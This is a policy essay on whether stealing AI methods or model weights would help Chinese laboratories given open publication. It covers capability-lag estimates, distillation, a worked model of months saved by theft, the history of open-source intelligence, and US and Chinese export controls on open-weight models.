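The best-known defenders of open research argue for only parts of this claim. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open source, including Meta's PyTorch and Llama, and had added new ideas. In his view, this showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, rather than China overtaking the United States. Matt Sheehan's remark that AI results "live on the internet" was about joint research. Neither said that theft from OpenAI would have yielded nothing useful.

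### Publication and rediscovery

In 2023 a competitor could find most of the design of a leading open model in papers, as 01.AI did. But the share of knowledge that is public is a poor guide to the value of the remaining secrets. Suppose a laboratory publishes 95 of its 100 useful methods. Every competitor can use those 95, so any lead it still has from better methods comes from the five it kept secret, which are the ones a thief would want.

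It is hard to establish how long such methods stay secret. Reasoning models are the best-documented case. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which reportedly grew into o1. DeepSeek released R1 and its training method in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1 but at least 14 months after OpenAI had its early results. Rediscovery therefore looks much slower when measured from OpenAI's discovery than from its announcement.

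One case also can't show what is typical. Outsiders usually learn that a method was secret only when somebody publishes or leaks it. If Google has kept a method secret for three years and nobody else has found it, that method won't appear in any list of rediscoveries, so the known examples make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

### Whether Chinese laboratories can use what they read

The premise about skill is the easiest to accept. In the 2023 interview with Welch and Schneider, Sheehan said that the United States and China ranked first and second in AI papers, both overall and among the best papers. Researchers from the two countries also wrote papers together almost five times as often as those from any other pair of countries. Sheehan thought people also overlooked the advantage China gained by building its own internet giants, which hired large numbers of engineers and had data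 from huge numbers of users.

The skill has since spread to more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Z.ai's work on DeepSeek's attention methods is more direct evidence of this, because its engineers had to work out why a published design performed badly in their own model and then fix it.

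Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is more doubtful about China as a whole. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout the economy, which takes a broad base of ordinary engineers. He had earlier written that China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them. This suggests that a stolen method would help China less than a published one, because a company that has to hide where a method came from can't easily share it. Ding's argument is about the wider economy, so it doesn't count against DeepSeek's ability to use a paper.

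Theft is also more worthwhile for companies with skilled engineers. DeepSeek or Alibaba could start testing a stolen training program right away, whereas a company without good engineers could do little with it.

### Whether chips are the main limit

Chinese laboratories need more chips than they can get. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

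But Z.ai's troubles in the same month point to a second limit. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American companies' improved defenses against distillation had partly caused the delay. If Z.ai could have learned everything it needed from papers, losing access to American models' answers should have mattered little. The answers may also have reduced its need for chips, since a laboratory without them has to generate more training data itself. Reuters describes Chinese distillation partly as a way to offset the chip controls.

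Better methods and data can make up for a large difference in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and that Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2, less than a hundredth as many. Yet a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 scored 140.4 on Epoch's index of general capability and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a difference within the margin of error. Moonshot had seven more months of published research to draw on, and American agencies say it also trained K2 on GPT-4o's answers.

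The premise about chips therefore supports the redundancy argument less than it seems to. A laboratory's training capacity is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses them, so a method that halves the computation needed is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. An American company could buy the extra chips instead, but a Chinese company that can't buy them has more reason to want the method, and to steal it if nobody has published it.

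### The case for protecting algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument on the other side in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little because much stronger models would soon replace it. He was more worried about the theft of methods. The laboratories were already developing the techniques for those later models, particularly in reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so he argued that they had to protect the techniques years before the weights. He thought they were judging their security by the standards of ordinary start-ups when they should have been using those of important defense projects.

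Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. A two-year lead in methods would then have the same effect as ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead the same effect as a hundred times as much. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also guessed that export controls had made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, and pointed out that leaked methods could cancel out that increase.

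Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code. The discussion was published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he named China as a country that spies on AI companies and assumed that some attempts had already succeeded. Amodei wanted the government's help in protecting companies like his own, and he gave no example of a $100 million secret.

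Still, a few lines could plausibly cost that much. If a laboratory trains 200 test models at $500,000 each and finds one change that works at full scale, it has spent $100 million on a change that an employee could memorize. Mahmood told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that experiments use the vast majority of computing power at many leading developers. A thief who obtained the results could skip most of those experiments.

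These secrets are also hard to keep because they are so short. An engineer can take one to a new employer without copying a file, and a competitor who guesses the idea can test it quickly. But a few lines of code may not work elsewhere, as most published changes to the transformer do not, so a thief would often need the surrounding code and experiment records too.

### How far Chinese models are behind

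Aschenbrenner's forecast of a lead measured in years can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of how far Chinese models have lagged behind American ones. Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher than the best Chinese score on that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. As of January 2026, the lag had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

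Small differences in score can change the lag considerably. At the start of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3 points and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had 146.8. The 1.5-point difference was too large to count as a tie, so Chinese models were still more than eight months behind on this measure. But the margin of error on each score was larger than this difference.

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine tests covering mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. The questions in two of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers.

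The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. In those tests, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months, and DeepSeek did worse. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

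| Source | Date | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Best Chinese models since 2023, general capability | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine tests | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |

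Epoch's figures fell from seven months to four, but Chinese laboratories may not have come closer in capability. Epoch put the average gap in 2026 at eight points. At the start of the year, the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max, so the gap in points had hardly changed. American models were probably improving faster, so the same number of points represented fewer months. This comparison is rough because one figure covers Chinese models and the other open-weight models, though most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

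AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose. The strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. It performed better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models, and the institutes did not estimate how many months behind it was.

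More recent figures also depend on the measure. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. Converting that percentage into months would require knowing how quickly scores on the same scale have been rising.

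### Why a capability lag is not a publication lag

These measurements compare finished models, so they don't show how long a method takes to reach China. An American company might publish a method on the day it releases the model that uses it. If a Chinese laboratory then needs two months to get the method working, four to train a model and one to test it, its model will be seven months behind even though the laboratory knew the method from the first day. The capability lag could also be only one month when the American company never publishes, if the Chinese laboratory has already found a similar method and releases an equally good model a month later.

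Chips, training data, distillation and companies' decisions about when to release a model also affect the lag. An American model doesn't count in these comparisons until its release, even if its developer already uses it internally.

Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, argued that distillation would naturally leave China consistently a few months behind, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to. But the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, which is not especially consistent. Chinese laboratories would also trail by some months if they were learning from papers, open weights and product announcements, so the lag does not show whether they relied on distillation or on these public sources.

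So far, the measurements count against Aschenbrenner's larger numbers. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the necessary computation every eight months. At that rate, a seven-month lead in methods is worth about 1.8 times as much computing power, and a tenfold advantage would take a lead of more than two years. Liang Wenfeng's fourfold estimate for mid-2024 lies between the two. Because Chinese developers have fewer chips, their models should lag further than their knowledge does. The gap in methods may therefore be shorter than seven months, unless distillation has masked some of it.

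### How many months a stolen method saves

A simple model can show when theft would be worth the trouble. The clock starts when an American laboratory discovers a method. A Chinese competitor can wait for the paper and learn to use it, or find the method itself, whichever is quicker. Theft saves the difference between that time and the time it takes to steal the method and get it working:

months saved = min(months to publication + months to absorb, months to own discovery) − months to steal and absorb

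The numbers below are invented, and the seven months to publication has nothing to do with Epoch's seven-month lag.

| | Published after 7 months | Published after 3 months | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication plus absorption | 7 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 | – |
| Own discovery | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Theft plus absorption | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Months saved | 5 | 1 | 14 |

When the paper comes out after three months, theft saves only one month, which would hardly justify the risk. If it came out after two months or less, theft would save no time, and the redundancy argument would be right. This was often the case in AI research when laboratories posted their results within weeks. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay for strategic papers moves its methods toward the first column. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4, so those methods belong in the last column.

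Secrecy makes theft much more valuable only when a method is also hard to find independently. Here, the competitor would need 18 months to find the unpublished method on its own. If it needed only ten, theft would save six months, just one more than when the paper comes out after seven months.

A shortage of chips makes methods harder to find, because experiments need chips too. A team that can run ten large tests a year will usually take longer to find a good method than one that can run a hundred. This is another reason a chip shortage can support the case for theft.

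A more skilled laboratory would discover a method sooner, but it could also put a stolen copy to use sooner, so skill can raise or lower the time that theft saves. Suppose three laboratories want the same unpublished method. A weak one would need 30 months to discover it or 24 to steal it and make it work, so theft saves six months. A strong one would need 18 months to discover it or four to steal and use it, so theft saves 14. An outstanding one would need six months or three, so theft saves three. Theft saves the most time for a laboratory that could use the secret quickly but would take much longer to discover it. Chinese laboratories are probably in that position with methods for very large training runs, which they lack the chips to test, and less so with attention designs, where they have often led.

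The model can also be applied to o1. If someone had stolen OpenAI's early work in November 2023 and DeepSeek had needed four months to use it, DeepSeek could have had the method in March 2024, ten months before it released R1. Ten months is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the time saved, because DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 base model, which it finished only in December 2024, and the same method might have achieved much less with an older base. The time saved on separate methods also can't simply be added up, because a laboratory can work on several at once and the slowest may delay a new model.

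### Why stolen weights are different

Someone who steals a method still has to train a model with it. Stolen weights are already trained, so they save the thief both the training run and the experiments before it. Mahmood also distinguishes trade secrets, which often take a lot of further work to use, from a stolen model, which a thief could run or fine-tune immediately.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. At the speed Meta achieved with the first LLaMA, that would take about 40 million chip-hours on A100s, or five and a half months on the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company owned. Copying a file with a trillion weights at one byte each would take a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company can slow the copying by restricting how fast data leaves its servers, which Anthropic began doing in 2025. At one megabit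 per second, the copy would take three months, which gives the company far more time to notice.

The redundancy argument is weak for the weights of the strongest closed models, because their developers don't publish them and a competitor can't work them out by reasoning alone. It has to train its own model, which takes the chips it lacks. It could instead use the best open-weight model, so theft adds roughly the capability lag. If Chinese models are seven months behind and it takes one month to steal a new American model and set it up, the thief gains six months. The advantage disappears as the thief's own models catch up, unless the thief uses the stolen model to train them or steals its successor.

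A gain of six months might not be worth much to a company. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies want to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. AISI spent about $85 running a long simulated attack with Anthropic's model. The same attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, though it got less far. American businesses also buy on price. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

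Intelligence agencies have different needs. Lohn said the motives for theft were growing because leading models had begun to give an advantage in cyberattacks. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try at the time, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. For an agency that wants to break into well-defended systems, a lag of a few months could be the difference between Kimi K3's zero successes in 41 tasks and the American models' 20.

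Mahmood cites a 2025 report in which industry insiders said they believed foreign governments regularly steal the weights of leading models. No public case has confirmed this. It would be alarming if true, because legal diffusion is a poor substitute for stealing weights.

### How China's government uses open sources

The Chinese state has collected foreign research legally for decades. In *China's STI Operations* (2021), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University described a national network of institutes that gather foreign scientific literature, analyze it and pass the results to officials, companies and researchers. They wrote that China treats open sources as its first choice for intelligence on science and technology, while American agencies mainly use them to support secret reporting. The network's central institute dates from 1956.

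In a 1991 Chinese manual, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who taught the collection of defense technology intelligence in Beijing, cited an estimate that public material could supply 80 percent or more of the intelligence a country needs. They argued that collectors who patiently combine small pieces of public information can often work out the outline of a secret. In one of their examples, American officials had declassified documents on thermonuclear weapons by mistake. They concluded that finding such documents is partly luck, but that regularly monitoring the same sources can make it routine.

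Huo and Wang wrote that the remaining 20 percent or less of intelligence still required special means, including satellites, eavesdropping and agents who buy or steal information. The 80 percent figure was a rough, pre-web estimate about defense technology, so it cannot be applied directly to AI. It also gives all intelligence equal weight, although the last fifth is largely what its owners most want to protect.

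Open collection can even show spies where to look. Papers list their authors, so a reader can learn who works on a subject and for whom. It can be just as informative when researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. A reader of AI papers could look for the same sign today by tracking which Google or OpenAI researchers stop publishing, and on what subjects.

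The Soviet atomic bomb program used both published and stolen information. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb that left out important technical details. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide, and spies filled in some of the gaps. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave the Soviet program confidence that the design was real. The Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without the spies, so they mostly saved time, as a stolen method does in the model above.

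China's record also fits a mixture of the two. Lohn lists intrusions going back more than twenty years, including Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. China collected scientific literature on a large scale throughout that period, so reading it did not replace theft, though it probably narrowed what was worth stealing. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google fit this pattern, since they went well beyond what Google had published about its machines, but there is no public evidence that anyone used open sources to choose them.

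Lohn expects the remaining items to become easier to steal. A thief who has the plans for an advanced chipmaking machine still lacks engineers' unwritten knowledge of how to keep it running. Companies are now writing down more of this kind of knowledge so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can copy it once it is in a file.

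## What restricting open publication would do

Better security at American laboratories protects the methods and weights they keep secret, but not the ones they publish. To keep knowledge from reaching China through papers, code and downloadable models, the United States would have to restrict publication. American officials considered restricting the publication of university science in the early 1980s, when the rival was the Soviet Union.

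### The Corson report and NSDD-189

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, examined whether open research was helping the Soviet military. It is usually called the Corson report after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. After secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but that very little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication.

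Intelligence officials told the panel that Soviet and East European intelligence organizations had obtained, by both open and secret means, about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organizations. In microelectronics, the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of chipmaking machines. None of the well-documented serious losses involved open scientific communication.

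The panel admitted that this evidence was incomplete. To measure the damage properly, analysts would have had to trace many pieces of information from an American laboratory to a Soviet weapon, and the agencies had only recently begun collecting the data. According to the National Academies, one of the agencies' main worries was know-how that papers seldom contain and that visiting scientists picked up by working on American projects.

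The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless the technology met every one of four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military applications, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
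- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel would have allowed only mild restrictions on work that did not need to be secret. For example, an agency that had paid for the research could have 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but could not order them. The panel preferred staying ahead through faster progress ("security by accomplishment") to relying on secrecy.

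President Reagan largely adopted this approach in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or NSDD-189, covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It leaves such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and makes classification the means of control when national security requires control. The directive still allows restrictions in existing laws, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive.

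NSDD-189 applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories. It never protected research that a company such as Meta pays for itself.

The Corson panel's finding applies more easily to AI papers than to weights. A Soviet engineer who read an American paper on chipmaking still needed furnaces to make the chips, but someone who downloads Llama has a working model. In the panel's terms, weights are closer to equipment than to scientific communication, and equipment was a large part of what the Soviet Union obtained.

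AI clearly meets the first two of the panel's conditions. The military benefit of open models is less certain. Chinese military researchers easily adapted Llama to make ChatBIT, but they did not show that it was useful in the field. The condition about sources is the hardest to meet in 2026, because Chinese laboratories publish models at least as capable as the American ones available for download. Some methods at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still meet it, but those companies already keep them secret.

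### How American export rules treat published models

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover information and software as well as goods. With a few exceptions, they stop applying to unclassified information once someone makes it available to the public without limiting its further distribution. Posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. A company might need a license to email an unpublished technical document to an engineer in Beijing, but not if the document is already on arXiv. The first LLaMA might not have qualified as published, because Meta gave it only to researchers it had approved.

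In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. The exemption for published weights made no practical difference at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, was trained with only a little over a third of that many operations.

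Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains the exemption on the grounds that weights cannot be contained once published. That is a good reason not to regulate copies already in circulation, but it doesn't explain why the government could not require a license before a company publishes them.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department began to withdraw it and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

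A year later the Commerce Department used a different method to restrict two closed models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lawyers still disagree about whether a company "exports" anything when its American servers answer a question from abroad. The Harvard Law Review discussed this problem that month.

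The Commerce Department needed no new law to send that letter, and it could try sending a similar one to a company about to release weights. The exclusion for published information does not protect weights until they are released. But the company could argue that the government was restricting its speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The full court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

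The argument for protecting weights as free speech is weaker than the one for source code, which programmers read to exchange ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections.

### Senator Hawley's bill and the companies' letter

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed a much broader ban on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also have barred American companies from doing AI research with Chinese organizations and from investing in Chinese AI. People who broke the trade bans would have faced the penalties in existing export law, which include up to 20 years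 in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

Hawley's bill combined limits on what American companies such as Meta may publish with limits on which Chinese models Americans may download and run. People often confuse the two, but only the first restricts what Chinese developers can learn from American releases. Banning DeepSeek's models in the United States might reduce the risk of hidden flaws or of dependence on a foreign supplier, but Chinese engineers could still read American papers. Read literally, Hawley's export ban could have covered posting weights online, since people in China can download them, and his import ban could have covered an American's download of DeepSeek's R1.

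Several writers oppose a ban on using Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes putting Chinese models through the same mandatory safety tests as all others.

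American companies campaigned for open weights in 2026. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that customers can adapt open models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. It says other businesses can build on open weights as they did on open-source software, but admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them. More than 230 companies and organizations signed the letter, according to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay in favor of open weights. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial interest in open weights, since people who download models need chips or rented computers to run them.

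Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such tests could still block some open releases, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

### What it would take to close each route

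*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on releasing weights is at least practical, because few American companies can train a leading model, each release is a deliberate decision, and a regulator could require a license beforehand. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Two plausible chokepoints are the time before a release and the supply of advanced chips.

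Papers would be much harder to control. Thousands of researchers write them, often with co-authors abroad, and an important method may fit into two lines of mathematics. American scientists also have broad constitutional rights to share unclassified results within the United States. The Corson panel pointed out that information available in the United States is in practice also available abroad. A rule meant to keep a paper from Chinese readers would therefore have to keep it from nearly all American readers too.

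Many papers would also be outside American jurisdiction. Two of the five main parts of Llama 2, RMSNorm and RoPE, came from Europe and China, so an American licensing office could have blocked publication of at most the other three.

Restricting code would have an effect between that of restricting papers and that of restricting weights. The government could restrict new versions of PyTorch or Megatron-LM, but Chinese companies already have the old versions, and the licenses let them keep using and changing the code. They would have to maintain their own versions, which would take engineers' time but would not stop them from training models.

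### What a rival would lose

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the danger that adversaries will use open AI to save years of work and billions of dollars, and gives DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek trained its own base model, so it is a better example of what adversaries gain from published papers than of what they gain from open weights. But the companies that fine-tuned Llama in 2023 and 2024 did avoid the training costs that Meta had paid, and no later American rule could have taken the Llama weights back.

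A restriction would slow a rival only until it found the same knowledge elsewhere. If an American laboratory would otherwise have published a method at once, the delay is roughly

months of delay = min(months until someone else publishes + months to absorb, months to own discovery) − months to absorb

Suppose a hypothetical Chinese laboratory needs two months to make a published method work, or 18 months to discover it alone. If the method is withheld but a competitor publishes something equivalent three months later, the laboratory has it working after five months instead of two, a delay of three months. If nobody else publishes, the laboratory takes 18 months instead of two, a delay of 16 months.

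The longer delay also makes theft more attractive, because stealing a method saves more time when nobody publishes it. If a restriction succeeded, the companies would therefore need better security.

How much restricting open weights could delay Chinese developers depends on how a new release compares with the models that are already public. Muse Spark Open was behind the best Chinese models, so blocking it would have done little to slow Chinese developers. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its strongest model, Chinese laboratories could immediately gain several months of capability. A license requirement for models clearly stronger than anything already available would cover such a release and leave most open releases unrestricted. The AI Diffusion Rule used a similar comparison for closed models.

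*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. The system is meant to prevent dangerous uses by anyone, so it might well allow the open release of a model that helped Chinese competitors but posed little other danger.

### What Americans and their allies would lose

Researchers outside the largest companies need weights to look inside a model, change it or repeat someone else's experiment. Among 2026 papers that used a single family of models, Dunivin's figures imply that about two-fifths of those using open-weight models used ones from outside China. Without American releases, many of these researchers would have to pay for a closed model and do without its weights, or switch to a Chinese model. If Congress also banned Chinese models, as Hawley proposed, they would have very few open-weight models left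 to choose from.

Developers in other countries could switch even more easily. Lawfare noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models and promoted it as one that anyone could download across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order did not cause these releases, since neither developer could have prepared a model in a day or two, but it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that Washington could not cut off access to.

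Schiffer (2026) argued in Just Security that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI once developers worldwide share and adapt models. I think that's right for methods and models that several countries publish. The argument is less convincing for the strongest closed models, which only their own companies can adapt, and for chips, which are physical goods.

By 2026 Chinese companies already led in open models, so an American restriction on open releases would mainly remove American models from the field. It would have more effect if China stopped publishing too.

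### Whether Beijing will limit its own releases

Both sides of that debate can cite Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. But he also called for security and controllability, and for better safeguards against losing control of AI.

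In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought the government had not decided how to balance the two. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, so it was not a new commitment to open weights. Webster also pointed out that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

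Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change this. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organize opposition would still have to reach people on Chinese platforms that check users' identities. He thought a model capable of serious cyberattacks on China was a more likely reason for a crackdown.

Two months later the Chinese government proposed rules that fit this prediction. The Commerce Ministry's *Announcement No. 48 of 2026*, issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. It would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code and require a license to export AI that helps find software flaws, according to *Commerce Ministry Explains Revisions to the Export Technology Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. It would also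 restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026).

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 are far below that limit, but Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would be above it. According to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), the ministry promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, so the limit may rise.

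The draft is less strict about open releases than about other exports. Its main difference from American practice is that a company would need a license, though one that is easy to get, before releasing restricted technology.

| | United States | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models already published | Outside export controls | Outside export controls |
| New open-weight releases | No general license requirement | Automatic license for restricted technology |
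| Closed weights sent abroad | License rule of January 2025, not enforced | License for restricted technology |
| Use over the internet | Order on two Anthropic models, lifted after 18 days | Not covered |

The ministry says companies could export almost as soon as they file for an automatic license. But a company would still have to tell the government about a restricted model before releasing it, and officials could later make approval harder. Exporters of the listed technologies had to register from 16 October, before comments on the draft closed on 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

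Observers read the draft differently. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. The automatic licenses support Thorbecke's reading. Officials also appear to have considered going further. In July, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Companies reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip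 Technology*.

Stricter Chinese rules would also hurt Chinese laboratories. If Beijing stopped open releases to keep them from Americans, companies such as Z.ai, which builds on DeepSeek's methods, would lose access to them too, unless the government found a way for competitors to share their best work privately.
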